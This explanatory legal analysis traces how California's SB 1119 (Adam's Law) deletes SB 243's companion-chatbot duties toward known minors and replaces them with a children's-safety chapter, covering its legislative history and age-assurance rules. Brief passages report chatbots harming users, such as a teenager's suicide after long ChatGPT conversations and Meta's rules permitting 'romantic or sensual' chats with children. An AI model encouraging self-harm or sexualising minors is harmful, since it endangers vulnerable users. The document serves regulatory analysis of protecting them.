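# How Adam's Law (SB 1119) replaces the minor provisions of California's SB 243

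## What SB 243 requires and what SB 1119 changes

SB 243 and SB 1119 are California laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives the companies that run these chatbots some duties toward every user and three more toward users they know to be minors. Those three duties, the minor provisions, are in section 22602(c) of the Business and Professions Code. SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, deletes section 22602(c), leaves the rest of SB 243 in place, and adds a separate chapter on children's safety, sections 21810 to 21818. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027.

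State Senator Steve Padilla wrote both SB 243 and SB 1119. New York enacted a law on companion chatbots in 2025, before California enacted SB 243, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), although *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, by Levi, McTigue and Slawe of the law firm Skadden, called SB 243 the first such federal or state law. The Forum says California was the first to include protections specifically for minors. SB 1119 replaces those protections with a much longer set of rules.

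### What counts as a companion chatbot

SB 1119 adopts SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, in section 22601(b), by cross-reference in section 21810.5(f). LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines it as an AI system that a person talks to in ordinary language and that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". The system must also be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

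Section 22601(b)(2) then takes three kinds of system out:

- bots whose only use is customer service, a business's operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis "related to source information";
- bots inside a video game that reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything else;
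- stand-alone voice assistants, such as a smart speaker, as long as they do not sustain a relationship with the user over time and are not likely to provoke an emotional response.

Neither law names ChatGPT or any other product. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its maker's purpose. ChatGPT adapts to the user, can carry details from one conversation to the next, and will provide companionship if asked. The exclusion for work tools probably does not apply to it, because that exclusion covers a bot "used only" for the listed purposes, and some people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets also use it to talk through a breakup.

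Before Newsom signed SB 243, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill's wording could cover a chatbot with a mainly business purpose if people could also use it for companionship. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) similarly expect SB 1119 to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum was more guarded. It thought companies offering general conversational tools might remain unsure whether they are covered, because so much depends on judgments such as when repeated contact becomes a "sustained" relationship.

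It is unclear whether a chatbot must be able to recall past interactions to count as a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong treat this ability as a requirement, but the statute's wording is looser. It mentions a sustained relationship after the phrase "including by", which can introduce an example as easily as a requirement. If it introduces an example, a chatbot that forgets everything between sessions could still qualify by meeting someone's social needs in a single session. The stricter reading also fits poorly with SB 1119, which requires operators to turn off memory between conversations by default for children. Under that reading, an operator could argue that the law no longer covers its chatbot once it complies with this requirement. The better reading is probably that the definition concerns what the system can do, regardless of the settings on a particular account.

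### Who counts as an operator

SB 243 defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot *platform* available to a user in California (section 22601(e)). SB 1119 defines it as a person who makes a *companion chatbot* available to a user in the state (section 21810.5(j)). Both definitions cover a company that runs its own chatbot in its own app. The change may matter for a company that offers a single chatbot through someone else's platform, which fits SB 1119's definition more clearly than SB 243's.

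SB 1119 also excludes two groups that SB 243 does not. A college or other postsecondary institution is not an operator when it offers a companion chatbot exclusively for use in educational settings, but high schools have no such exclusion. An employer is not an operator when it offers a companion chatbot exclusively to its own employees, contractors or other personnel for use at work.

These exclusions apply only within Adam's Law, so a college that meets SB 243's definition still owes SB 243's duties to every user. But the few minors who are college students or employees lose a little protection. SB 243 entitles a 17-year-old student to the minor provisions if the college knows the student's age. SB 1119 deletes those provisions and exempts the college from what replaces them. A 17-year-old employee who uses a general assistant at work loses the same protection if the assistant meets SB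 243's definition.

A third limit is that most of the new chapter binds only operators that allow child users after determining age (section 21810.5(j)(1)(B)). SB 1119 defines a "child" as anyone under 18, while SB 243 uses "minor" and does not define it. As Eichen and Leong explain, an operator that identifies and excludes minors has to do little more than meet the age requirement and publish a description of how it does so.

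### SB 243, section by section

The table shows who benefits from each part of SB 243 and what SB 1119 does to it.

| Section | What it provides | Owed to | Under SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22601 | Definitions | No duty | Kept |
| 22602(a) | Notice that the chatbot is not human, where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | Every user | Kept |
| 22602(b) | A protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services; the operator must publish the details | Every user | Kept |
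| 22602(c) | The three minor provisions | Known minors only | Deleted |
| 22603 | From 1 July 2027, a yearly report on crisis referrals and suicide protocols | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Kept |
| 22604 | A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Every user | Kept |
| 22605 | A right to sue over violations | Anyone whom a violation injures | Kept |
| 22606 | SB 243's duties add to those in other laws | No duty | Kept |

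Section 22602(a) requires the notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, and SB 243 gives no guidance on when that is the case. Levi and colleagues suggested that companies might give the notice even if they think most customers know they are talking to a machine, since a wrong guess could lead to a lawsuit. An operator without the protocol required by section 22602(b) must stop its chatbot from engaging with users.

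Section 22604 requires an operator to disclose, in the app, browser or other format people use to reach the platform, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Although the warning is about minors, the section is not one of the minor provisions, because it covers users of all ages, regardless of what the operator knows about their ages. SB 243 sets no wording or timing for the warning and does not require it to be "clear and conspicuous", as the notice in section 22602(a) must be. SB 1119 does not change section 22604, so the warning will have to appear both on services that admit only adults and on services that operators have redesigned for children under Adam's Law.

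### The three minor provisions

Section 22602(c) applies to "a user that the operator knows is a minor". The operator then has three duties toward that user:

1. Tell the user that they are "interacting with artificial intelligence".
2. Show the user, by default, a "clear and conspicuous" notification at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notification must remind the user to take a break, and also that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human".
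3. Institute "reasonable measures" to prevent two things: the chatbot "producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct", and the chatbot "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

The AI disclosure goes further than the notice for all users under section 22602(a), because operators must give it to known minors even if no reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. However, section 22602(c)(1) does not specify when or how operators must make the disclosure.

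SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or directly urging a minor to engage in sexual conduct. An explicit written story sent to a 14-year-old would fall outside this duty, as long as the chatbot did not urge the child to engage in such conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes the duty more broadly, as requiring operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material.

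All three duties also depend on the word "knows", which SB 243 does not define. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in 2025 that the word's meaning may depend on what information an operator collects about its users. An operator that never learns a user's age may not owe that user any of these duties.

### How SB 1119 changes the text

SB 1119 removes the minor provisions by restating section 22602 without them, rather than by expressly repealing them. California bills amend a section by setting it out in full as amended. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps subdivisions (a) and (b) of section 22602 word for word and ends the section there. The Legislative Counsel, the office that drafts bills for the legislature, states the deletion explicitly in the digest at the head of the bill. GovBuddy, a bill-tracking site, omits the deletion from its own short summary.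 The summary also includes a yearly report on audits that the Attorney General would publish starting in 2028, which appears nowhere in the chaptered text.

The replacement is in a different chapter of the code. Apart from its name and definitions (21810 and 21810.5), it is made up as follows:

- Section 21811 requires operators to determine users' ages or else give everyone most of the protections meant for children.
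- Section 21812 holds most of the duties toward children, among them risk assessments, default settings that only a parent can change, and limits on what the chatbot may do in conversation.
- Section 21812.5 deals with notifying parents and preserving records after serious self-harm or a death.
- Section 21813 restricts advertising and the use of children's data.
- Section 21814 requires outside audits. SB 1119 contains two versions of it, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027.
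- Section 21815 has the Attorney General set up a way for consumers to submit complaints.
- Section 21816 covers lawsuits and penalties.

Section 21818 provides that nothing in the new chapter requires an operator to violate federal law. Section 21817 makes the chapter's duties cumulative with those in other law, as section 22606 does for SB 243, so an operator with child users has to comply with both chapters. It cannot, for instance, use the new crisis protocol for children in place of the protocol that section 22602(b) requires for all users.

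### The other law signed on 10 September

According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a summary by lawyers at DLA Piper, two laws signed on 10 September amend SB 243, and SB 1119 makes the more substantial revisions. The other law, SB 867, which Padilla also wrote, bans toys containing companion chatbots.

SB 867 adds section 22604.5 to SB 243's chapter (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, 2026). The section bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with intent to sell or exchange it, and offering one to a retailer. It expires on 1 January 2031. SB 867 also amends section 22601 to define a "toy" as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, gives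 the example of teddy bears that run on the same technology as chatbots such as Grok.

SB 867 reprints the definition of a companion chatbot and its three exclusions unchanged. The only other edits to section 22601 give the definition of "video game" a new letter and slightly reword the cross-reference for "sexually explicit conduct". Adam's Law therefore borrows SB 243's original definition.

SB 867 also leaves section 22602 unchanged. Its official title, in LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), lists only sections 22601 and 22604.5. The bill's digest mentions the duty to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, but there the Legislative Counsel was describing the law before either bill. GovBuddy's summary wrongly presents that duty as a new requirement of SB 867. SB 867 does not restore anything that SB 1119 deletes.

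The toy ban is in SB 243's chapter, so the right to sue in section 22605 applies to it. The ban binds manufacturers and shops as well as operators, but it covers only toys whose chatbot meets the definition in section 22601. It might not cover a doll with a simple voice assistant that forms no lasting relationship and is unlikely to stir a child's emotions. If the legislature lets the ban expire in 2031, chatbot toys will become lawful under this chapter again, but anyone who makes the chatbots in them available would then have to comply with Adam's Law.

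## Why the legislature deleted the minor provisions

For most of 2026, SB 1119 would have added a chapter on children's safety and kept all of SB 243 in force, while a separate bill, SB 300, would have made the minor provisions stricter. On 17 August, two weeks before the final votes, the legislature amended SB 1119 so that it would delete the minor provisions in section 22602(c). Senate staff later explained that the bill was deleting provisions that overlapped with it. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, had complained about that overlap. The deletion was probably a response to the complaint, although the staff did not mention TechNet.

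### The veto of AB 1064

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The same month he vetoed AB 1064, a much stricter bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 243 requires operators to take particular steps for users they know are minors. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging a child to self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

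Newsom thought AB 1064 was too broad. In his veto message, excerpted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a January hearing, *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), he warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He also argued that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely, and that the state cannot prepare them for a future full of AI by keeping them away from it.

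The worry about a ban is plausible because a chatbot built on a large language model composes its replies as it goes, and its developer cannot rule out every bad one. If "foreseeably capable" covered any failure that a developer could imagine, few chatbots would have been lawful for minors. A court might have read the phrase more narrowly, but operators would have had to offer chatbots to minors without knowing whether it would.

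In his veto message, Newsom also listed three protections for younger users in SB 243, which he had just signed: AI disclosure, break reminders and limits on sexual material. He promised to work with legislators in 2026 on a bill that would "build on the framework established by SB 243". The bill he eventually signed replaced those three protections with its own rules.

### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored AB 1064 and then, in early 2026, joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the measure dealt with age assurance (finding out how old users are), risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement. SB 1119 covers the same subjects, and the committee's staff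 wrote that the bill sought to build on the measure's framework.

Children Now, an advocacy group, found that the measure had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. Child safety advocates joined civil society and technology policy groups in criticizing the measure's origins. Their open letter, published on 18 March, was titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California".

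Loopholes in a ballot measure could also have been hard to close. Under article II, section 10 of the state constitution, the legislature cannot amend a statute adopted by initiative without voter approval, unless the initiative allows it.

Business groups also preferred that the legislature handle the subject. In a letter of 14 April, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed SB 1119 unless Padilla amended it. But they called the bill an important step in the right direction and welcomed its keeping the subject in the legislature, "where it belongs".

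Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted their campaign so that the legislature could deal with the issue. However, Assembly staff noted in their analysis of the bill's 17 August version (available from CalMatters, 2026) that the ballot committee remained open. The two organizations could presumably have tried again if the bill had failed, which gave legislators another reason to pass one.

### SB 300 would have tightened the minor provisions

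Padilla had already started on a smaller fix. SB 300 began in February 2025 as a bill about public officials' conflicts of interest. On 5 January 2026, four days after SB 243 took effect, he replaced its contents with an amendment to section 22602. The new text kept all three minor provisions and did not touch the wording of the AI disclosure or the break reminder. It made three changes, which appear in the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026):

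| SB 243 | SB 300 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "a user that the operator knows is a minor" | "actual knowledge that a user is a minor" | Little change by itself, but it matches the wording of the state's law on age signals |
| "Institute reasonable measures to prevent" | "Prevent" | An operator could be liable even if it had taken sensible precautions |
| "producing visual material" | "producing or facilitating the exchange of material" | The duty would extend beyond images, for example to explicit stories |

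The first change caused some confusion. The bill's operative text uses an "actual knowledge" standard, but the Legislative Counsel's digest describes the new standard as "constructive knowledge", which would also cover an operator that ought to have known a user was a minor. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported SB 300 partly because it mistakenly believed the bill set a constructive knowledge standard, and it praised the bill for holding operators responsible even without direct confirmation of a user's age.

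The words "actual knowledge" in section 22602(c) may still have had a purpose. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, a developer that receives an age signal for a user is deemed to have actual knowledge of that user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff included this rule in their summary of existing law. Using the same phrase in section 22602(c) would have made it harder for operators to argue that a signal did not give them actual knowledge.

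Most of the argument was about the other two changes. Supporters wanted the limit on sexual material to cover text. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. SB 243's limit on visual material does not cover such conversations, and SB 300 would have covered the sexually explicit ones. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, another supporter, wanted operators to be required to prevent this material, while SB 243 requires only reasonable measures.

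TechNet, the Chamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association answered that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it had gaps. They also objected to combining a flat duty to "prevent" with SB 243's private right of action, which lets an injured person sue. They argued that a single explicit reply could then make an operator liable, whatever its safeguards and however hard it had tried to comply.

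In *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that operators would be liable regardless of the measures they took. But they were unsympathetic, writing that if the companies really faced significant liability, this raised "significant questions about the safety of these products for minors".

That answer is fair for a company whose chatbot regularly produces sexual content for teenagers, but less convincing for a homework assistant that fails once in several million conversations. The surest way for the assistant's operator to avoid liability under SB 300 would have been to turn away every user it knew to be a minor, and Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 to prevent that kind of result.

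The Senate passed SB 300 38–0, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it 13–0 on 13 August. But on 30 August, a day before the deadline for passing bills, the Assembly set it aside without a floor vote, moving it to the inactive file at the request of Assembly Member Aguiar-Curry. The bill's history does not include a reason, but the obvious one is that SB 1119 by then deleted the subdivision that SB 300 was meant to improve, so the legislature could not sensibly enact both.

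### SB 1119 began as an addition to SB 243

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February as a single sentence stating the intent to legislate on chatbots and children's safety. He added the full proposal on 25 March. Assembly Members Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried a companion bill, AB 2023, through the Assembly, and a Senate committee analysis describes the two bills as identical.

At this stage, the new rules were meant to apply alongside SB 243's. The Office of Senator Padilla said that the twin bills "build upon" the earlier law, and neither changed its text. The new chapter was to start at section 22610, shortly after SB 243's last section. In the spring, Senate staff suggested adding a clause to make SB 1119's duties cumulative with those in other laws, as AB 2023 already did. The version before the Assembly on 1 July included that clause. An operator with child users would have had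 to comply with both SB 243's minor provisions and the new chapter.

SB 1119 addressed many of the same harms as AB 1064, including encouragement of self-harm and violence and sexual interactions with children, but it did not ban chatbots capable of causing them. Under the final text, operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of harmful behaviors (section 21812(d)(5)). SB 300 would have removed that wording from SB 243. Padilla's two bills therefore differed on how strict the duty should be, and the more lenient standard became law.

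By mid-August Wicks and Bauer-Kahan had become joint authors of SB 1119, and Assembly staff expected it to be the bill that moved forward. The Senate put AB 2023 on its inactive file on 30 August at Padilla's request, as LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records. AB 2023's title still mentioned only the new chapter, and only SB 1119 deleted the minor provisions.

### TechNet's complaint about overlap

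TechNet opposed SB 1119, objecting to fixed time limits for children and to outside audits, which legislators had dropped from SB 243 in 2025. It also objected to having two laws on the same subject, the complaint most relevant to the minor provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted that complaint at length in its 1 July analysis.

Part of the complaint was about timing. SB 243's main duties had only just taken effect and its reporting duty would not start until July 2027, so legislators had no evidence of whether the law was working. TechNet then described four places where the two laws would cover the same ground:

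- **Notices to minors.** SB 243 had its three-hourly reminder, and SB 1119 required an AI notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". TechNet said operators could not tell which standard governed, or whether meeting one would satisfy the other.
- **Crisis protocols.** Both laws required a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but with different procedures. Operators might have to maintain two.
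- **Sexual content.** The laws used different legal standards for much the same material.
- **Lawsuits.** Injured users could sue under SB 243, children and parents could sue under SB 1119, and public prosecutors could bring cases under SB 1119 as well. One conversation with a minor might lead to all three.

TechNet overstated the problem when it called the first three of these "direct operational conflicts". Its letter describes no case where obeying one law would mean breaking the other. An operator could probably have satisfied both by giving a child a simply worded notice every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. It could also have written one crisis protocol that met the stricter rule on each point. The argument about lawsuits is stronger, because missing a single notice could have violated two statutes, each with its own right to sue.

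TechNet asked the legislature to harmonize the two laws. The committee's staff took up the request, writing that the author "may wish to align existing law and this bill", but did not suggest how. Deleting the older provisions was only one option. SB 1119 lets an operator reuse a risk assessment that it carried out for another law, if the scope and effect are substantially similar (section 21812(a)(3)). The drafters could have written a similar rule for notices and kept the three-hour maximum.

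### The amendment of 17 August

LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists five sets of amendments to the bill, dated 25 March, 28 April, 25 June, 17 August and 28 August. The deletion first appears in the 17 August version, the first after the committee's suggestion. Its digest adds that the bill "would delete those provisions" that apply when an operator knows a user is a minor.

The same amendment added a general duty on operators to keep their chatbots from exposing minors to unreasonable risks of covered harm, which is SB 1119's term for the four kinds of harm that operators must assess and reduce. This duty might have made up for some of what the deletion removed, but the 28 August amendment took it out without restoring the deleted provisions.

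Senate staff gave a brief official reason for the deletion in a floor analysis dated 31 August, which CalMatters reproduces. The first change they listed was that the Assembly's amendments "strike overlapping provisions from existing law".

The sequence of events and the wording are good circumstantial evidence that TechNet influenced the deletion. TechNet complained of overlap, the committee's staff suggested aligning the laws, the next version of the bill deleted the older provisions, and Senate staff gave overlap as the explanation. But the bill's authors may also have wanted a single set of rules for children for their own reasons. If they meant the deletion to win TechNet over, it did not work, since TechNet still opposed the bill on 31 August.

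The deletion resolved only part of TechNet's complaint. It removed the duplicate rules on notices and sexual content, because SB 243's versions were in the deleted section 22602(c). The two crisis protocols remain, because SB 243's is in section 22602(b). Both private rights to sue also remain, although a child can no longer use SB 243's to enforce the minor provisions once they are gone. The deletion arguably made the timing worse from TechNet's point of view, because legislators were now replacing rules that had been in force for less than eight months, still without evidence of how well they worked.

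On 31 August the Assembly passed SB 1119 by 69 votes to 4, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 39 votes to 0. The bill, which then went to Newsom, built on the framework OpenAI had backed in the ballot measure. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI over his death.

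## From knowing that a user is a minor to finding out every user's age

SB 243's minor provisions protect only users the operator knows are minors, and the law doesn't define "knows" or require operators to ask for a date of birth. An operator that asks and gets honest answers takes on duties that a competitor may avoid by not asking.

An operator may also learn a user's age by accident. For example, a girl might tell a chatbot that she is nervous about starting ninth grade. Her message is then on the operator's servers, but if no employee reads it, it is unclear whether the operator "knows" she is a minor. SB 300 would have changed the wording to "actual knowledge" without settling that question.

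Under SB 1119, protection no longer depends on whether the operator knows that a user is a minor. Section 21811 requires every operator either to determine its users' ages or to give all of them most of the protections meant for children. Unlike most of the new duties, this one has no delayed start date of its own. According to Eichen and Leong, many other states' chatbot laws still protect only minors whose age the operator knows or has reason to know. Colorado's 2026 law is an exception because it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

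### The age signal

An operator that chooses to determine ages must start with the Digital Age Assurance Act (section 21811(a)(1)). The legislature passed that act in 2025 as AB 1043, and it becomes operative on 1 January 2027. The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), has the operating system collect a user's age once and pass it on to apps:

1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user. The person answering must be an adult or the user's parent.
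2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. This is the age signal.
4. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.

The developer never receives the birth date, and SB 1119 does not require it. SB 1119's rules change only at ages 16 and 18, and both are boundaries between the age brackets. The chapter stops protecting users as children at 18, and it has a different rule on chatbot memory for 16- and 17-year-olds. Parents must also be able to block access for a child under 16.

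A developer must set the signal aside if the developer has "clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different. AB 1856, a 2026 law that amends the act, adds that the developer then has actual knowledge of the age indicated by that information. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives the example of a parent who has told the developer the age of a child with a subaccount, but it does not mention what users say in conversation. Chatbot operators hold far more records of conversation than most app developers do, so they will have to decide whether a remark about ninth grade is clear and convincing. One remark probably is not, since an adult might be writing fiction or asking on a child's behalf, but months of talk about homework and a fifteenth birthday might be.

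The larger weakness is that nobody checks the age entered into the device. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, observed in *California's Digital Age Assurance Act should make age disclosure voluntary* that users "can easily provide a false age". According to Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law*, the Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, argues that AB 1043 does not mandate age assurance at all. The association has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but it is right that the act relies on parents answering honestly and on children not setting up their own phones.

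### When there is no signal

Some users will not have a signal. A chatbot that exists only as a website has no app to request one. AB 1856 exempts operating systems whose licenses let anyone copy, modify and redistribute them, which would cover most versions of Linux. Operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to start asking for an age on devices set up before 2027.

If the operator cannot determine a user's age from the signal, section 21811(a)(2) refers the operator to the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, a 2024 law usually called SB 976. SB 976 restricts notifications at night and during school hours, as well as "addictive feeds", which choose posts based on a user's behavior. It is changing in the same way as the chatbot rules. Until the end of 2026, it protects users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, a platform needs a parent's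 consent to provide these features unless it actually knows that the user is not a minor or has "reasonably determined" this.

The cross-reference in section 21811(a)(2) is clumsy because it directs a chatbot operator to "rely on the age determination" made under SB 976, as if one already existed. A company such as Meta may have made one for its social media users, but a company that offers only a chatbot, with no feed, never had to. Eichen and Leong read the provision to mean that the operator makes the determination itself, using SB 976's standard. That reading is more sensible, because otherwise the fallback would be useless to most of the operators who need it.

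SB 976's standard also gives an operator less information than the signal does, because it concerns only whether a user is a minor. An operator that estimates a user's age from a photograph and cannot rule out that the user is 17 still does not know whether to apply the memory rule for older teenagers or the one for younger children. Applying the stricter rule would be the cautious choice.

### The Attorney General's rules on age checks

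SB 976 requires the Attorney General to adopt regulations on how to make a reasonable determination. The Attorney General's department published proposed rules on 15 May 2026 and explained them in the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. Operators may choose their own method, as long as it is reasonably effective at identifying minors and they can test it and measure its accuracy. Combined with Eichen and Leong's account of the permitted methods, the proposal would work out as follows:

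| Method | Under the proposed rules |
|---|---|
| The user states an age or ticks a box | Not acceptable |
| Terms of service that ban minors | Not acceptable |
| A payment method that minors can also use | Not acceptable |
| Estimating age from the user's face | Acceptable, if the operator guards against photos, recordings and altered faces, and works to reduce differences in accuracy between demographic groups |
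| Government identification | Acceptable, but not as the only option |
| A cryptographic check that confirms whether someone is a minor and reveals nothing else | Acceptable |

An operator also could not treat someone as an adult based on an inconclusive result, or ignore what it already knows about a user, including information it uses for marketing. It would have to publish a report on its methods and their accuracy, and let users appeal if it judges them to be minors or cannot classify them.

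The proposed rules therefore treat a self-reported age differently on a website than on a phone. If a 15-year-old types a false birth date into a chatbot's website, the operator may not rely on it. But if she enters the same date while setting up her phone, the phone sends a signal that she is an adult, and the rules treat that signal as actual knowledge of her age unless the operator has clear and convincing information to the contrary.

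The proposal may also make it hard to use one age check for two laws. *FPF Submits Comments to Inform California Children's Social Media Protections Rulemaking Process*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that SB 976 lets companies use age data to comply with that law "or with another applicable law". The proposed rules leave out that last phrase and require companies to delete the data once they have complied with SB 976. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot might have to check the same person twice, even though SB 1119 directs it to rely on the first check.

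The rules are due by 1 January 2027, but the California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments in late November, according to its status page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the final version, and fewer than 30 remained in the year. The office can work faster, but the rules may well be late. If they are, chatbot operators would have to apply the words "reasonably determined" without official guidance on what they mean.

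### AB 1856 and websites

For a time, the legislature considered extending the age signal to the web. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 6 May, describes a parallel system for browsers and for websites that other laws require to verify ages. Many chatbot websites would probably have been among those websites because of SB 1119.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, opposed the idea, and a Senate committee removed it from the bill. EFF withdrew its opposition in a letter of 15 July, *A.B. 1856* (2026), and thanked Wicks, the bill's author, for dropping language that would have forced browsers and websites to adopt the signals. Newsom signed the narrower bill on 10 September, the same day he signed SB 1119.

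A browser signal would have disclosed to a website only which of four age brackets the user was in. Without it, an operator that wants to determine a web visitor's age has to use something like a face scan or an identity document, which reveals much more. EFF had good reasons to resist a signal that would follow people from site to site, but on chatbot sites the alternative may be worse for privacy.

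Under the final AB 1856, an app's signal also applies on the developer's own website when the user creates an account or logs in there from the same device (Civil Code section 1798.501(d)(2)). Another clause covers any "platform of an application", including a website where the user can create an account, but does not mention the device. It is therefore unclear whether the signal applies when the user logs in from a different computer.

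### Protecting everyone as a child

Section 21811(b) lets an operator skip age checks if it applies sections 21812(d) and 21813 to every user. Section 21812(d) contains the safeguards for children's conversations and accounts, and section 21813 covers advertising and data. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, an earlier law on children's privacy, gives online businesses a similar choice between estimating ages and protecting everyone.

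If the operator has actual knowledge that a user is not a child, it may relax only the default settings, such as the limits on memory and daily use. The other safeguards still apply, so a chatbot would have to avoid expressing romantic interest even in a 40-year-old. Few companies that sell romantic companions to adults will choose this route. It suits a homework helper or a simple web assistant much better, particularly if the operator does not want to collect images of faces or identity documents.

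The drafting may leave a gap. Most of the new chapter binds only an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined" (section 21810.5(j)(1)(B)). An operator that protects everyone never determines anyone's age, so it could argue that it must provide the safeguards in section 21811(b) but not the risk assessments or the outside audits. A court might well reject that argument, since it would let a service open to children of every age avoid having its risks examined. But the text gives it some support, and the legislature could have ruled it out with a few more words.

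### Three users

Suppose a mother sets up her 15-year-old daughter's phone and enters the correct birth date. When the girl first opens a chatbot app, the operator receives her age bracket, 13 to 15. If the operator admits children, it must give her the child safeguards once those are in force; otherwise, it must keep her out.

If she set up the phone herself and claimed to be 30, the operator would receive the adult bracket and treat her as an adult, unless it had clear and convincing information that she was younger. The same would happen if she borrowed her father's tablet, because the signal describes the device's main user. AB 1856 protects a developer that complies in good faith from liability for an erroneous signal.

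If the same child logs in to the operator's website through a browser on her own phone, the age signal from the app still applies. A sensible operator will have saved her age bracket with her account, so it should recognize her on a school laptop too, whatever AB 1856 requires.

But suppose she has never installed the app and opens the website on a library computer. The operator receives no signal of her age, so if it determines users' ages, it must reasonably determine hers under SB 976's standard. If the proposed rules become final, asking for her birth date will not be enough. She might have to let the site estimate her age from her face, which is more likely to classify her correctly at 15 than it would be at 17.

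An adult using a phone may never notice an age check, because the device already sends the adult age bracket. In a browser, he might refuse to show his face or his driver's license. The proposed rules would require the operator to offer an alternative to identification, but he could refuse that too.

SB 1119 has no rule for a user who refuses an age check. Under SB 976, a platform must treat a user as a minor unless it can establish that he is an adult, and a chatbot operator would be wise to do the same. An operator that admits children would then give the user who refused its children's version, while one that excludes children would deny him access. An operator that has chosen to protect everyone would not ask for his age, but it would apply the children's time limits until it learned that he was an adult.

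### Operators that exclude children

An operator that excludes children only has to meet the age duties in section 21811 and publish an accurate description of how it does so (section 21812(b)), though it can face penalties for violating either requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not include this exemption in its detailed summary of the June version, so the legislature probably added it in one of the August amendments.

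The exemption makes sense, because a service with no child users has no use for parental controls. But it also makes excluding children cheaper than admitting them. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the California Department of Justice estimated that age assurance under SB 976 would cost operators with the largest user bases an average of $82,707 in the first year. An operator that needs similar checks for its chatbot has to pay for them whether or not it admits children, but if it excludes children, it avoids the cost of designing a children's version, assessing its risks and defending lawsuits over it.

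Character.AI lets users talk with invented or imitated characters. In October 2025, before SB 1119 existed, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Families were suing it at the time over harm to their children. The company said it would check ages with its own model and outside tools, and that teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

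Under SB 1119, a company with such a ban would have to request the age signal in its app before relying on its own model. In a browser, the model would have to meet SB 976's standard, and an inconclusive estimate would not be enough. The company would also need to ensure that nothing it still offered teenagers was a companion chatbot. A story tool that replied in character and remembered the user might be one, and the company would then be letting children use a companion chatbot despite its ban.

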